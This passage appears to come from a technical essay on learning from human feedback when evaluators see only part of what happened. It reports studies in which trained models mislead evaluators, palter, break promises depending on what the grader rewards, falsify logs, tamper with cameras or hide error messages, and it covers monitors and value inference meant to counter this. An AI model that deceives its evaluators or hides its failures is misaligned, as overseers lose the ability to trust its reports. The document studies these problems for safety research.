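The share of correct outputs barely changed. The evaluators spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model and wrote slightly more tests, so they had not become lazier. When answering questions, the trained model invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Its programs were harder to read and often passed all the tests the evaluators wrote. In one case, a program that passed all the evaluator's tests passed only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the full set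 but failed the evaluator's first test.

The programming result fits the account of selection well. Before training, passing a few simple tests was reasonable evidence that a program was correct. Training rewarded the model for programs that passed the two simplest tests, which made that evidence less reliable. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, incorrect programs misled people far less often.

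The size of these effects is now in doubt. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that it cut the stories to about a tenth of their average length. For 86 to 88% of the questions, the remaining text was not enough to determine the answer. The model that assigned the rewards was not given the story. About a third of the programming problems were also incomplete.

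Chandna and colleagues repaired the set-up for the questions with general preferences and switched to a newer language model. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% during training (guessing would score 50%). They did not repeat the human study or retrain on the other two tasks, so the programming result has not been tested in the same way. They accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, but question how strong its effect is in normal training.

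The flaw Chandna and colleagues found resembles the vault example after the burglars improve. A model that can't see the story has no honest way to do better than guessing, so training can raise its score only by making its arguments more persuasive. Once the model could read the story, it could win approval more easily by being right. The comparison is limited, though, because when they cut the story again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance and did not fall as the reward rose. A lack of honest options was therefore not enough to reproduce the original result.

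*Machine Bullshit* (2025) also finds that approval rose along with misleading language. RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect rating by 48%, to more than 80%. On the Marketplace benchmark, it also increased empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and *paltering*, which means misleading people with statements that are literally true. Paltering is especially hard to catch by checking facts, because each statement is true.

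*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) tests how far a model's honesty depends on what it believes will earn a reward. The researchers compared versions of a model from early and late in reinforcement learning. They taught some copies of each that the grader rewards finishing the task while the company's leadership demands honesty, and taught other copies the reverse. The early version broke an explicit promise about as often with either belief. The late version broke it in only 9% of cases when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, and much more often when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task. The pattern was the same in a task where the model could falsify a log.

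This makes it unreliable to measure a model's honesty once and use the result as a prior. The late version would look honest in a test where it expected a reward for honesty, but the honesty rate measured there would be wrong for a job where it expected a reward for finishing. An audit of the early version would also have missed how much the late version's behavior depended on the grader.

Li and colleagues try to remove the agent's incentive to mislead the evaluator. They train a second language model, the monitor, to read the full record of what the agent did and report any deception it finds. A separate verifier checks each accusation against the record. If the verifier confirms an accusation, the agent loses reward and the monitor gains some, but the monitor loses reward for a false accusation. Li and colleagues prove that honest behaviour is the only stable outcome if the verifier is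 accurate enough and the expected penalty exceeds what the agent gains from the evaluator's error.

In the vault, a system that tampers earns 0.90 for each good picture, while an honest system on the hard task earns almost nothing. An expected penalty above 0.90 would make tampering unprofitable. If the monitor and verifier catch only one case of tampering in ten, the penalty for each caught case has to exceed 9.

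With small language models, the method reduced deception in role-playing tasks by 26.0% more than the best alternative. Honest task success was 15.3% higher than with the best alternative on a search task and 39.8% higher on a shopping task. The gains persisted when a weaker model monitored a stronger one. But the monitor, unlike the human evaluator, has access to the whole record. If the vault's plan is too complicated for the monitor to follow, or the tampering leaves no trace in the record, the verifier has nothing to confirm and the agent keeps its reward.

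## Learning a person's values from judgments made through observations

A monitor can penalise the deception it catches, but people still judge the rest through pictures and logs. Standard RLHF treats those judgments as if they described the states themselves. Given an accurate model of what a person believes on seeing each picture, a system could instead use the person's scores for the pictures to infer how they value the states behind them.

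Suppose an image could come from state X or state Y. A person who gives X a probability of 0.8 and Y a probability of 0.2 scores the image 5. If the score is the average value under those beliefs, then

0.8 × V(X) + 0.2 × V(Y) = 5

Values of 5 for both states fit this equation. So do 6.25 for X and 0 for Y, or 0 for X and 25 for Y. These solutions rank the states differently, and asking about the same image again will not show which one is correct.

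A second image helps if it gives the person different beliefs. Suppose the person thinks it is 30% likely to show X and 70% likely to show Y, and scores it 2.5. Only V(X) = 6 and V(Y) = 1 fit both scores. The method works even if the person's beliefs about the world are quite wrong, because the system only needs to know what those beliefs are. If it wrongly takes the person's beliefs about the first image to be 90% X and 10% Y, it infers values of about 5.4 and 1.25.

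That error is small because the person formed very different beliefs from the two images. Suppose the second image had instead led to beliefs of 0.75 and 0.25, giving a score of 4.75. If a system assumed that the beliefs from the first image were 0.76 and 0.24, when they were 0.8 and 0.2, it would infer values of 11 for X and −14 for Y.

### The belief matrix

Lang and colleagues collect a person's beliefs in a *belief matrix*, B, with one row for each observation and one column for each thing that might have happened. In the example, the rows are (0.8, 0.2) and (0.3, 0.7). Multiplying B by the column of values gives the scores. In the full version, each column of B stands for a whole run of the agent, and the values are the returns G.

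People in RLHF usually compare two behaviours and don't give scores. In the model that Lang and colleagues use, the probability that a person prefers observation o to observation o′ is

σ( β × [ (BG)(o) − (BG)(o′) ] ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

and β measures how reliably the person picks the option that seems better. With β = 1, the person in the example prefers the first image 92% of the time, because the scores differ by 2.5. Comparisons reveal the values only up to a constant, but that is enough to show that X is better than Y by 5, and an agent choosing between them needs nothing more.

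The belief matrix B acts on values much as the sensor in the two-pixel example acted on brightness. Its null space contains every change to the values that leaves all the scores the same. If the camera is deterministic and two runs look alike, there are more runs than observations, so B always has a nontrivial null space. If an image could come from ten different runs, their values can change in nine independent ways without changing the image's score.

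A noisy sensor can reveal more about a person's values than a deterministic one, because different readings can leave the person with different beliefs about the same states. In one of Lang and colleagues' examples, the observation points to the correct one of two states two times in three. A person who starts with even odds ends up with beliefs of (2/3, 1/3) or (1/3, 2/3). If their scores are 0 and 1 respectively, the values of the two states are −1 and 2. The weight sensor under the pedestal has the same effect. The first owner scores a picture of a diamond at 0.99 with a normal weight reading and at −5.79 with an abnormal one. A system can recover the values 1 and −9 from those two scores and the owner's beliefs.

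Noise in the observations doesn't always make it possible to learn the states' values from scores. Suppose three states are equally likely in advance, and the third produces each observation exactly as often as an even mixture of the other two would. Then raising the third state's value by 2 and lowering each of the others by 1 changes no score. Someone who could look repeatedly would eventually work out which state it was, but scores given after a single look would never determine the states' values.

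### The ambiguity that remains

Values also have a structure that can make up for missing observations. In the usual model of reinforcement learning, the return of a run is the sum of the rewards for the states it passes through, perhaps with later rewards counting for less. Lang and colleagues write Γ for the matrix that turns rewards into returns. Its *image*, im Γ, is the set of all returns that some choice of rewards could produce. Their Theorem 5.2 states that a return function G̃ fits all the feedback if and only if

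G̃ = G + G′ + c, with G′ in ker B ∩ im Γ

Here G is the person's true return function, c is a constant, and ker B is the null space of B. The set ker B ∩ im Γ is the *ambiguity*. The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons and exact knowledge of the person's beliefs, so no learning program can use the feedback alone to determine what the theorem leaves open.

The function σ is one-to-one, so the choice probabilities determine the differences between the scores. Two return functions that fit these probabilities must therefore produce the same scores up to a constant. Once that constant is removed, their difference lies in the null space of B. Both return functions come from rewards, so their difference does too.

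The software assistant that installs Python and perhaps NumPy shows how the structure helps. Only one log is ambiguous: if it mentions only Python, the assistant may have stopped there or installed NumPy quietly. But the value of stopping after Python equals

(failing at NumPy after installing Python) + (doing nothing at all) − (failing at NumPy straight away)

because the rewards for the individual states cancel. Each of those three runs leaves a log of its own, so the feedback determines what stopping is worth. Suppose the evaluator gives a quiet success a probability of 10% and scores the ambiguous log 0.5 higher than that. Then a quiet success must be worth 5 more than stopping, and no ambiguity is left.

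Timing can help in the same way. Lang and colleagues describe two hidden states that look identical but tend to last for different times before something recognisable happens. A short wait and a long wait lead to different beliefs about which hidden state occurred, so the scores given after each wait together determine the values of both states.

### Harmful values that fit all the feedback

The vault has no such help if the picture is all the owner ever sees. The first owner's odds are 45 to 1 that the diamond is safe, and the score is 0.78. Write a for the value of a safe diamond and b for the value of a vault with a tampered camera. Every pair with

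45a + b = 36

fits the score. The truth, a = 1 and b = −9, is one such pair. Another is a = 0 and b = 36, and a system that settled on it would replace the diamond with a false picture whenever it could. The less likely a person thinks a state is, the more its value can change without affecting the score. Raising the value of tampering by 45 requires lowering the value of a safe diamond by only 1.

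Hidden error messages are a similar case. In the CUDA task, a successful installation is worth 11 and leaves the same log whether error messages are on or off. An evaluator who thinks the two equally likely would give the same feedback if success were instead worth 1 with error messages on and 21 with them off. Suppose an installation succeeds half the time and the user minds a hidden failure slightly more than a visible one. Under these wrong values, switching off the messages scores 8 on average and leaving them on scores −1.5. An assistant that learned them would hide its failures, even if its designers had modelled the evaluator's beliefs perfectly.

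Standard RLHF gives the same value to all states that look alike. In the vault example, it gives both states 0.78, which also fits the equation. This can work better than modeling the person's beliefs. Lang and colleagues give an example with three options, two of which look alike and are equally bad. Standard RLHF values all three correctly, but a system that models the person's beliefs can wrongly raise one bad option above the good one and lower the other bad one to compensate.

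So the system needs a rule for choosing among the value functions that fit the person's judgments, which is in effect a prior over what people want. Lang and colleagues suggest looking for learning methods that favour safe answers or act cautiously. A simple version works for the vault. Suppose the system assumes that every state is worth between −10 and 10, and judges each plan by the lowest values that fit the owner's judgments. A safe diamond is then worth at least 0.58, while tampering could be worth −10, so the system protects the diamond. The owner's confidence that the diamond is there helps, because it keeps the range of possible values for a safe diamond narrow. The rule would work less well for an owner who thought a good outcome was rare.

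### When the assumed beliefs are slightly wrong

Nobody will know a person's beliefs exactly. Theorem 5.4 of Lang and colleagues covers small mistakes, on the condition that the true belief matrix leaves no ambiguity. Suppose the matrix the system uses differs from the true one by at most ρ, and the system picks the returns whose predicted scores come closest to the real ones. If ρ is small enough, then

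‖G̃ − G‖ ≤ ρ × ‖G‖ × Q

where ‖ ‖ measures the size of a list of numbers and Q depends only on the true belief matrix and the structure of the rewards. Halving the mistake in the beliefs halves the guaranteed limit on the error in the returns, and the same limit applies to the error in the value of any policy.

Q is large when different observations lead to nearly the same beliefs. In the example with states X and Y, the matrix is square, so a simpler version of the theorem applies, and it covers mistakes of size up to 0.25. Mistaking 0.8 and 0.2 for 0.9 and 0.1 is a mistake of size 0.14, and the theorem guarantees that the value of any policy is off by at most 7.0. The largest actual error was 0.58, so the guarantee is very loose. For the two images that led to similar beliefs, the theorem covers mistakes only up to size 0.022. The mistake there was 0.057, so the guarantee didn't apply,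 and the inferred value of Y was off by 15.

The ambiguity condition matters more than the looseness. If some change to the values leaves every score the same, the error has no limit even with a perfect belief matrix.

### Results with a simulated evaluator

Lang and colleagues tried this on four versions of the installation tasks in which standard RLHF had failed. They gave the learning program the simulated evaluator's exact beliefs and its exact choice probabilities for 28 pairs of runs. The program fitted rewards to those choices, and the researchers computed the best policy for the fitted rewards. All ten repetitions led to the same policies.

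| Task and chance of success | Evaluator's belief about a silent log | Standard RLHF | With the evaluator's beliefs modelled | Ambiguity left? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% | 50% hidden failure | Try, and hide errors | Try, and hide errors | Yes |
| CUDA, 10% | 90% hidden failure | Try, and show errors | Stop after the drivers (best) | Yes |
| NumPy, 50% | 90% quiet success | Stop after Python | Install quietly (best) | No |
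| NumPy, 50% | 10% quiet success | Install with a long log | Install quietly (best) | No |

Modelling the beliefs produced the best policy in three of the four cases. Lang and colleagues attribute the second row to luck, because the feedback in that case also fits harmful rewards, which the program happened not to select. The two NumPy results are better evidence, since the theorem predicts them. They show that the calculation works when someone supplies the correct beliefs, though supplying them is the hard part in practice.

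The best policy can still look bad to the person who supplied the feedback. In the second row, the assistant correctly stops after installing the drivers, but an evaluator who is 90% sure that a silent log means a hidden failure undervalues that run by 5.4. A company using this method would have to keep a policy that its evaluators disliked because it trusted a model of their mistakes.

### Beliefs about features

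A belief matrix with a column for every possible run would be far too large to write down. Lang and Forré therefore replace whole runs with *features*, the properties a person cares about, such as whether a program is valid. Each run contains every feature to some degree, and each observation leads the person to believe that every feature is present to some degree. The value of a run is the sum of the actual degrees, each multiplied by how much the person likes that feature. The score of an observation is the same sum with the believed degrees in place of the actual ones.

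A *human belief model* consists of a list of features, a rule that gives their true strengths in each run, a rule that gives the strengths a person would believe they have, and anything known in advance about which likes and dislikes are possible. It leaves out only how much the person likes each feature, which has to be inferred from the feedback.

Their first example concerns stories for a child called Alice, who reads four of them:

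| Story | Rule-breaking | Non-linear storytelling | Scariness | Moral lessons | Alice's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −3 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

Subtracting twice the score of story 2 from the score of story 4 shows that non-linear storytelling is worth 2. Moral lessons are then worth −1, scariness 1 and rule-breaking −2. Four scores are enough to calculate the value of any story, including ones Alice has never read. Three would be enough if the system were given in advance the fact that children who like scary stories dislike moral lessons to the same degree.

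In their next, more worrying example, a person judges four pieces of code and misses a security vulnerability in one of them. The other three have no vulnerabilities. Because the person never believes a vulnerability is present, the scores contain no information about how much the person minds vulnerabilities, so a value function that rewards them fits the scores as well as the true one.

Adding a fifth piece of code whose vulnerability the person does notice removes the ambiguity. Suppose, for illustration, that validity is worth 2 and a vulnerability −5. The person scores the code with the missed vulnerability at 2 and the code with the noticed one at −3. A system that correctly models which vulnerability the person missed will infer −5 for a vulnerability. A system that assumes the person noticed both has to fit two different scores to what it treats as the same features, and the best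 fit is −2.5. Without the fifth piece of code, that system would infer 0, meaning that the person doesn't mind vulnerabilities at all.

Lang and Forré call a belief model *complete* if the feedback leaves no ambiguity. This holds whenever the true features of every possible run are a weighted sum of the features that people believe they see in some observations. In practice, people must notice each kind of problem sometimes, but not every time.

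For the vault, this suggests showing the owner clumsy tampering and using their reaction to estimate the value of tampering that nobody can detect. That works only if both kinds of tampering have the same feature to the same degree. Much of the −9 is the harm from a theft that nobody knows to investigate, and clumsy tampering doesn't cause that harm because the owner notices it. A system that learned only from clumsy cases would probably underestimate how bad the hidden ones are. The belief model would need a separate feature for the owner being unaware of a theft, and no owner can notice that feature while it is present.

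### Models that cover the true one

Nobody has a complete list of the features a person uses. Lang and Forré prove that an exact list is unnecessary if the system has a model that *covers* the true one, meaning that it can produce every combination of values for runs and scores for observations that the true model can. If the covering model is also complete, any values it fits to the scores are the person's true values. Making a model more flexible helps it cover the true one, but a covering model is always at least as ambiguous as the model it covers, so extra flexibility can also make it incomplete.

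One example uses a simulated hand and button on a two-by-two grid. The evaluator watches from below and cannot tell the upper squares from the lower ones. The person wants the hand to press the button and does not care whether the scene is rotated or mirrored. A model that allows a different reward for each exact layout covers the person's model but is ambiguous. It could give +1 for pressing in one layout and −1 for pressing in its mirror image, and since both look the same from below, the two always cancel in the scores. Requiring the model to give mirror images and rotations the same reward removes the ambiguity without a second camera, and the model still covers the person's because the person does not care about those differences.

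For realistic tasks, Lang and Forré propose using the internal activity of a large AI model as the list of features. Other researchers have found that simple linear calculations can often extract human concepts from this activity. The theory requires only that such a translation into the person's features exists, and nobody has to find it. The procedure would be:

1. Feed each observation to a version of the AI model that understands it about as well as the evaluator does, and record its internal activity.
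2. Find the weights on that activity that best predict the evaluator's scores.
3. Feed complete runs to the full AI model, and apply the same weights to its activity to obtain their values.

Lang and Forré suggest three ways to build the version in the first step. If the evaluator lacks information but not skill, the same AI model can be used, given only what the evaluator saw. Otherwise, one could instruct the model to think like a typical human evaluator, or use a copy from earlier in its training that has similar blind spots. They regard this step as the most speculative and have not tested the proposal. A model told to think like a person may write what a person would write while its internal activity still represents the vulnerability that the person would miss.

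The first option is close to standard RLHF and would take little work to try. In standard RLHF, the reward model may receive the full record of a run while the evaluator sees only part of it, the picture. The reward model can then learn to associate hidden tampering with the high score the evaluator gave the picture. Under the first option, the reward model is trained only on the picture and receives the full record afterwards.

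Even so, the human simulator from the Alignment Research Center's thought experiment could return. The AI model may represent both "the diamond is safe" and "a person would think the diamond is safe". If the model sees only what the evaluator saw, these two features may agree on every observation. Training could then put the weights on either one, and the covering model would be incomplete in the theory's terms. The features differ only when the model receives the full record of a run with hidden tampering. Training would therefore need some observations in which the AI model and the evaluator disagree about whether the diamond is safe, and a correct account of what the evaluator believed.

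### When the system cannot see the state either

Lang and colleagues assume that the learning system can see the true states, but often it can't. A chatbot receives a user's words and clicks, but the user's goals and misunderstandings remain hidden. In *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, Zolnouri and Cayci (2026) study a system that has to estimate the hidden state using a model of the world it learned from data. An error in that model leads to wrong beliefs about the state, then to wrong descriptions of the behaviours people compared, and finally to wrong rewards.

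The limit on the error in the rewards has three parts. The first comes from having a finite number of comparisons, the second from errors in the learned model of the world, and the third from an adjustment that keeps the calculation stable when the comparisons contain little information about some feature. Collecting more comparisons from people would reduce only the first part.

Wrong beliefs can also build up over time, since each new estimate starts from the previous one. Zolnouri and Cayci prove that after t steps the average error in the beliefs is at most

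c × (1 − αᵗ) / (1 − α), with α = (1 − κ_P)(4 − 3κ_Φ)

provided α is below 1. The number c reflects the errors in the learned model. κ_P is the smallest overlap between the futures of any two states: it is 1 if every state leads to the same next states with the same probabilities, and 0 if two states have no possible next state in common. κ_Φ measures the overlap between the observations that two states produce in the same way. With κ_P = 0.8 and κ_Φ = 0.5, α is 0.5, and the error never exceeds 2c however long the system runs.

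The condition suits situations where the past soon stops affecting the future, which isn't true of a vault. A diamond stolen today will almost certainly still be missing tomorrow, so a safe vault and a robbed one have very different futures. If κ_P were 0.001, α would be at least 0.999. The theorem would then allow an error of about 1,000c, or give no limit if α reached 1. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the error in a real system might be smaller. Zolnouri and Cayci ran synthetic experiments on each stage of the process.

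### Full inspections and real people

Lang and colleagues also mention that combining a few hard-to-obtain judgments by people who see everything with many easier ones by people who see only part would reduce the reliance on modelling beliefs. They cite work by Mallen and Belrose on this trade-off. A full inspection adds a row with a single 1 to the belief matrix, because the person knows which state occurred. One such row is enough in the vault example. If the owner inspects a vault with a tampered camera and values it at b = −9, the equation 45a + b = 36 gives a = 1 for a safe diamond.

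Judgments made through observations are a poor way to learn the value of rare states. Even if the system already knew that a safe diamond is worth 1, an error of 0.1 in the owner's score for the picture would change the inferred value of tampering by 4.6. It therefore seems best to save inspections for rare states that might be very bad, but finding these states by chance is slow. If the first owner's beliefs are right, someone would have to open 46 vaults on average to find one case of tampering behind a picture of a diamond.

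A person can sometimes judge a situation from a description instead of an inspection. Lang and Forré allow the observations to be simulations that test a person's opinion of particular situations. For example, an owner can say how bad an undetected theft would be without having suffered one, as long as somebody thinks to ask.

Using any of these methods with real people requires finding out what they believe. Lang and colleagues avoided this step in their experiments by writing the simulated evaluator's beliefs themselves. Scores alone are not enough to determine both beliefs and values. The second owner scores a picture of a diamond at −0.58 because that owner thinks tampering is fairly likely and puts the loss at 9, but someone with the first owner's beliefs who put the loss at about 72 would give the same score. Reddy and colleagues' assistant learned how real people misread what they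 saw, but only after it had found out each person's goal. The vault's owner could similarly value fully described situations first and then score pictures. If the loss is already known to be 9, a score of −0.58 implies that this owner gives tampering a probability of 0.158.

People's expectations about something as simple as the direction of light differ and can change with the task. A belief matrix measured in an interview might therefore be wrong for the same owner watching a monitor at night. Two owners with the same values but different beliefs help the system because their scores of 0.78 and −0.58 for the same picture together determine the values 1 and −9. But if the system assumes that two owners have the same values when they don't, it will mistake a disagreement about how bad a theft is for a disagreement about how likely one is.
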